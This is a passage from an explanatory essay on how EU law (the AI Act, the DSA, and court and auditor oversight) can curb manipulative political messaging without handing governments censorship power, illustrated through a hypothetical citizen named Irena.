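| Disclosure of who pays for political messages | Collect the names of the organisers' donors |
| Register of algorithms | Find out which settings to change, then demand the changes |
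| Public warnings | Warn people only about foreign chatbots and opposition media |
| Right to a chronological feed | Very little, since nobody judges the content |

Lawmakers can reduce the danger by regulating how a message reaches people instead of what it says. For example, a judge can decide without reading any posts whether Facebook remembers a setting. Narrow definitions also help. The European Commission says the AI Act's bans need to be interpreted narrowly because they carry the highest fines, and the requirement of significant harm stops an official from punishing a company merely for a persuasive political message. That requirement is also why the ban would probably not help Irena. To protect her better, a legislature would have to give the regulator more power over political speech.

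Who enforces the rules also matters. The EU divides enforcement of the AI Act among the Commission's AI Office, national authorities and the EU's data protection supervisor, but governments choose many of the people in charge. Letting citizens sue adds a check that a regulator can't easily block. Meta argued that the Commission and other regulators, not national courts, should handle its dispute with Bits of Freedom. If the courts had agreed, Dutch users would still have been waiting for the Commission, which by July 2026 had not explained in detail what the rule requires.

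Auditors can work without any power to remove content. If they publish their questions and methods, others can repeat the tests, which makes bias easier to expose in an auditor than in a censor. The DSA also requires platforms to report how many government orders to remove illegal content they receive, which gives the public some view of what officials are doing.

None of this restrains a ministry that controls the courts and can jail the auditors. Irena would then depend on help from abroad, such as a foreign newspaper's warning about her government's chatbot, and she would need to be able to read it.
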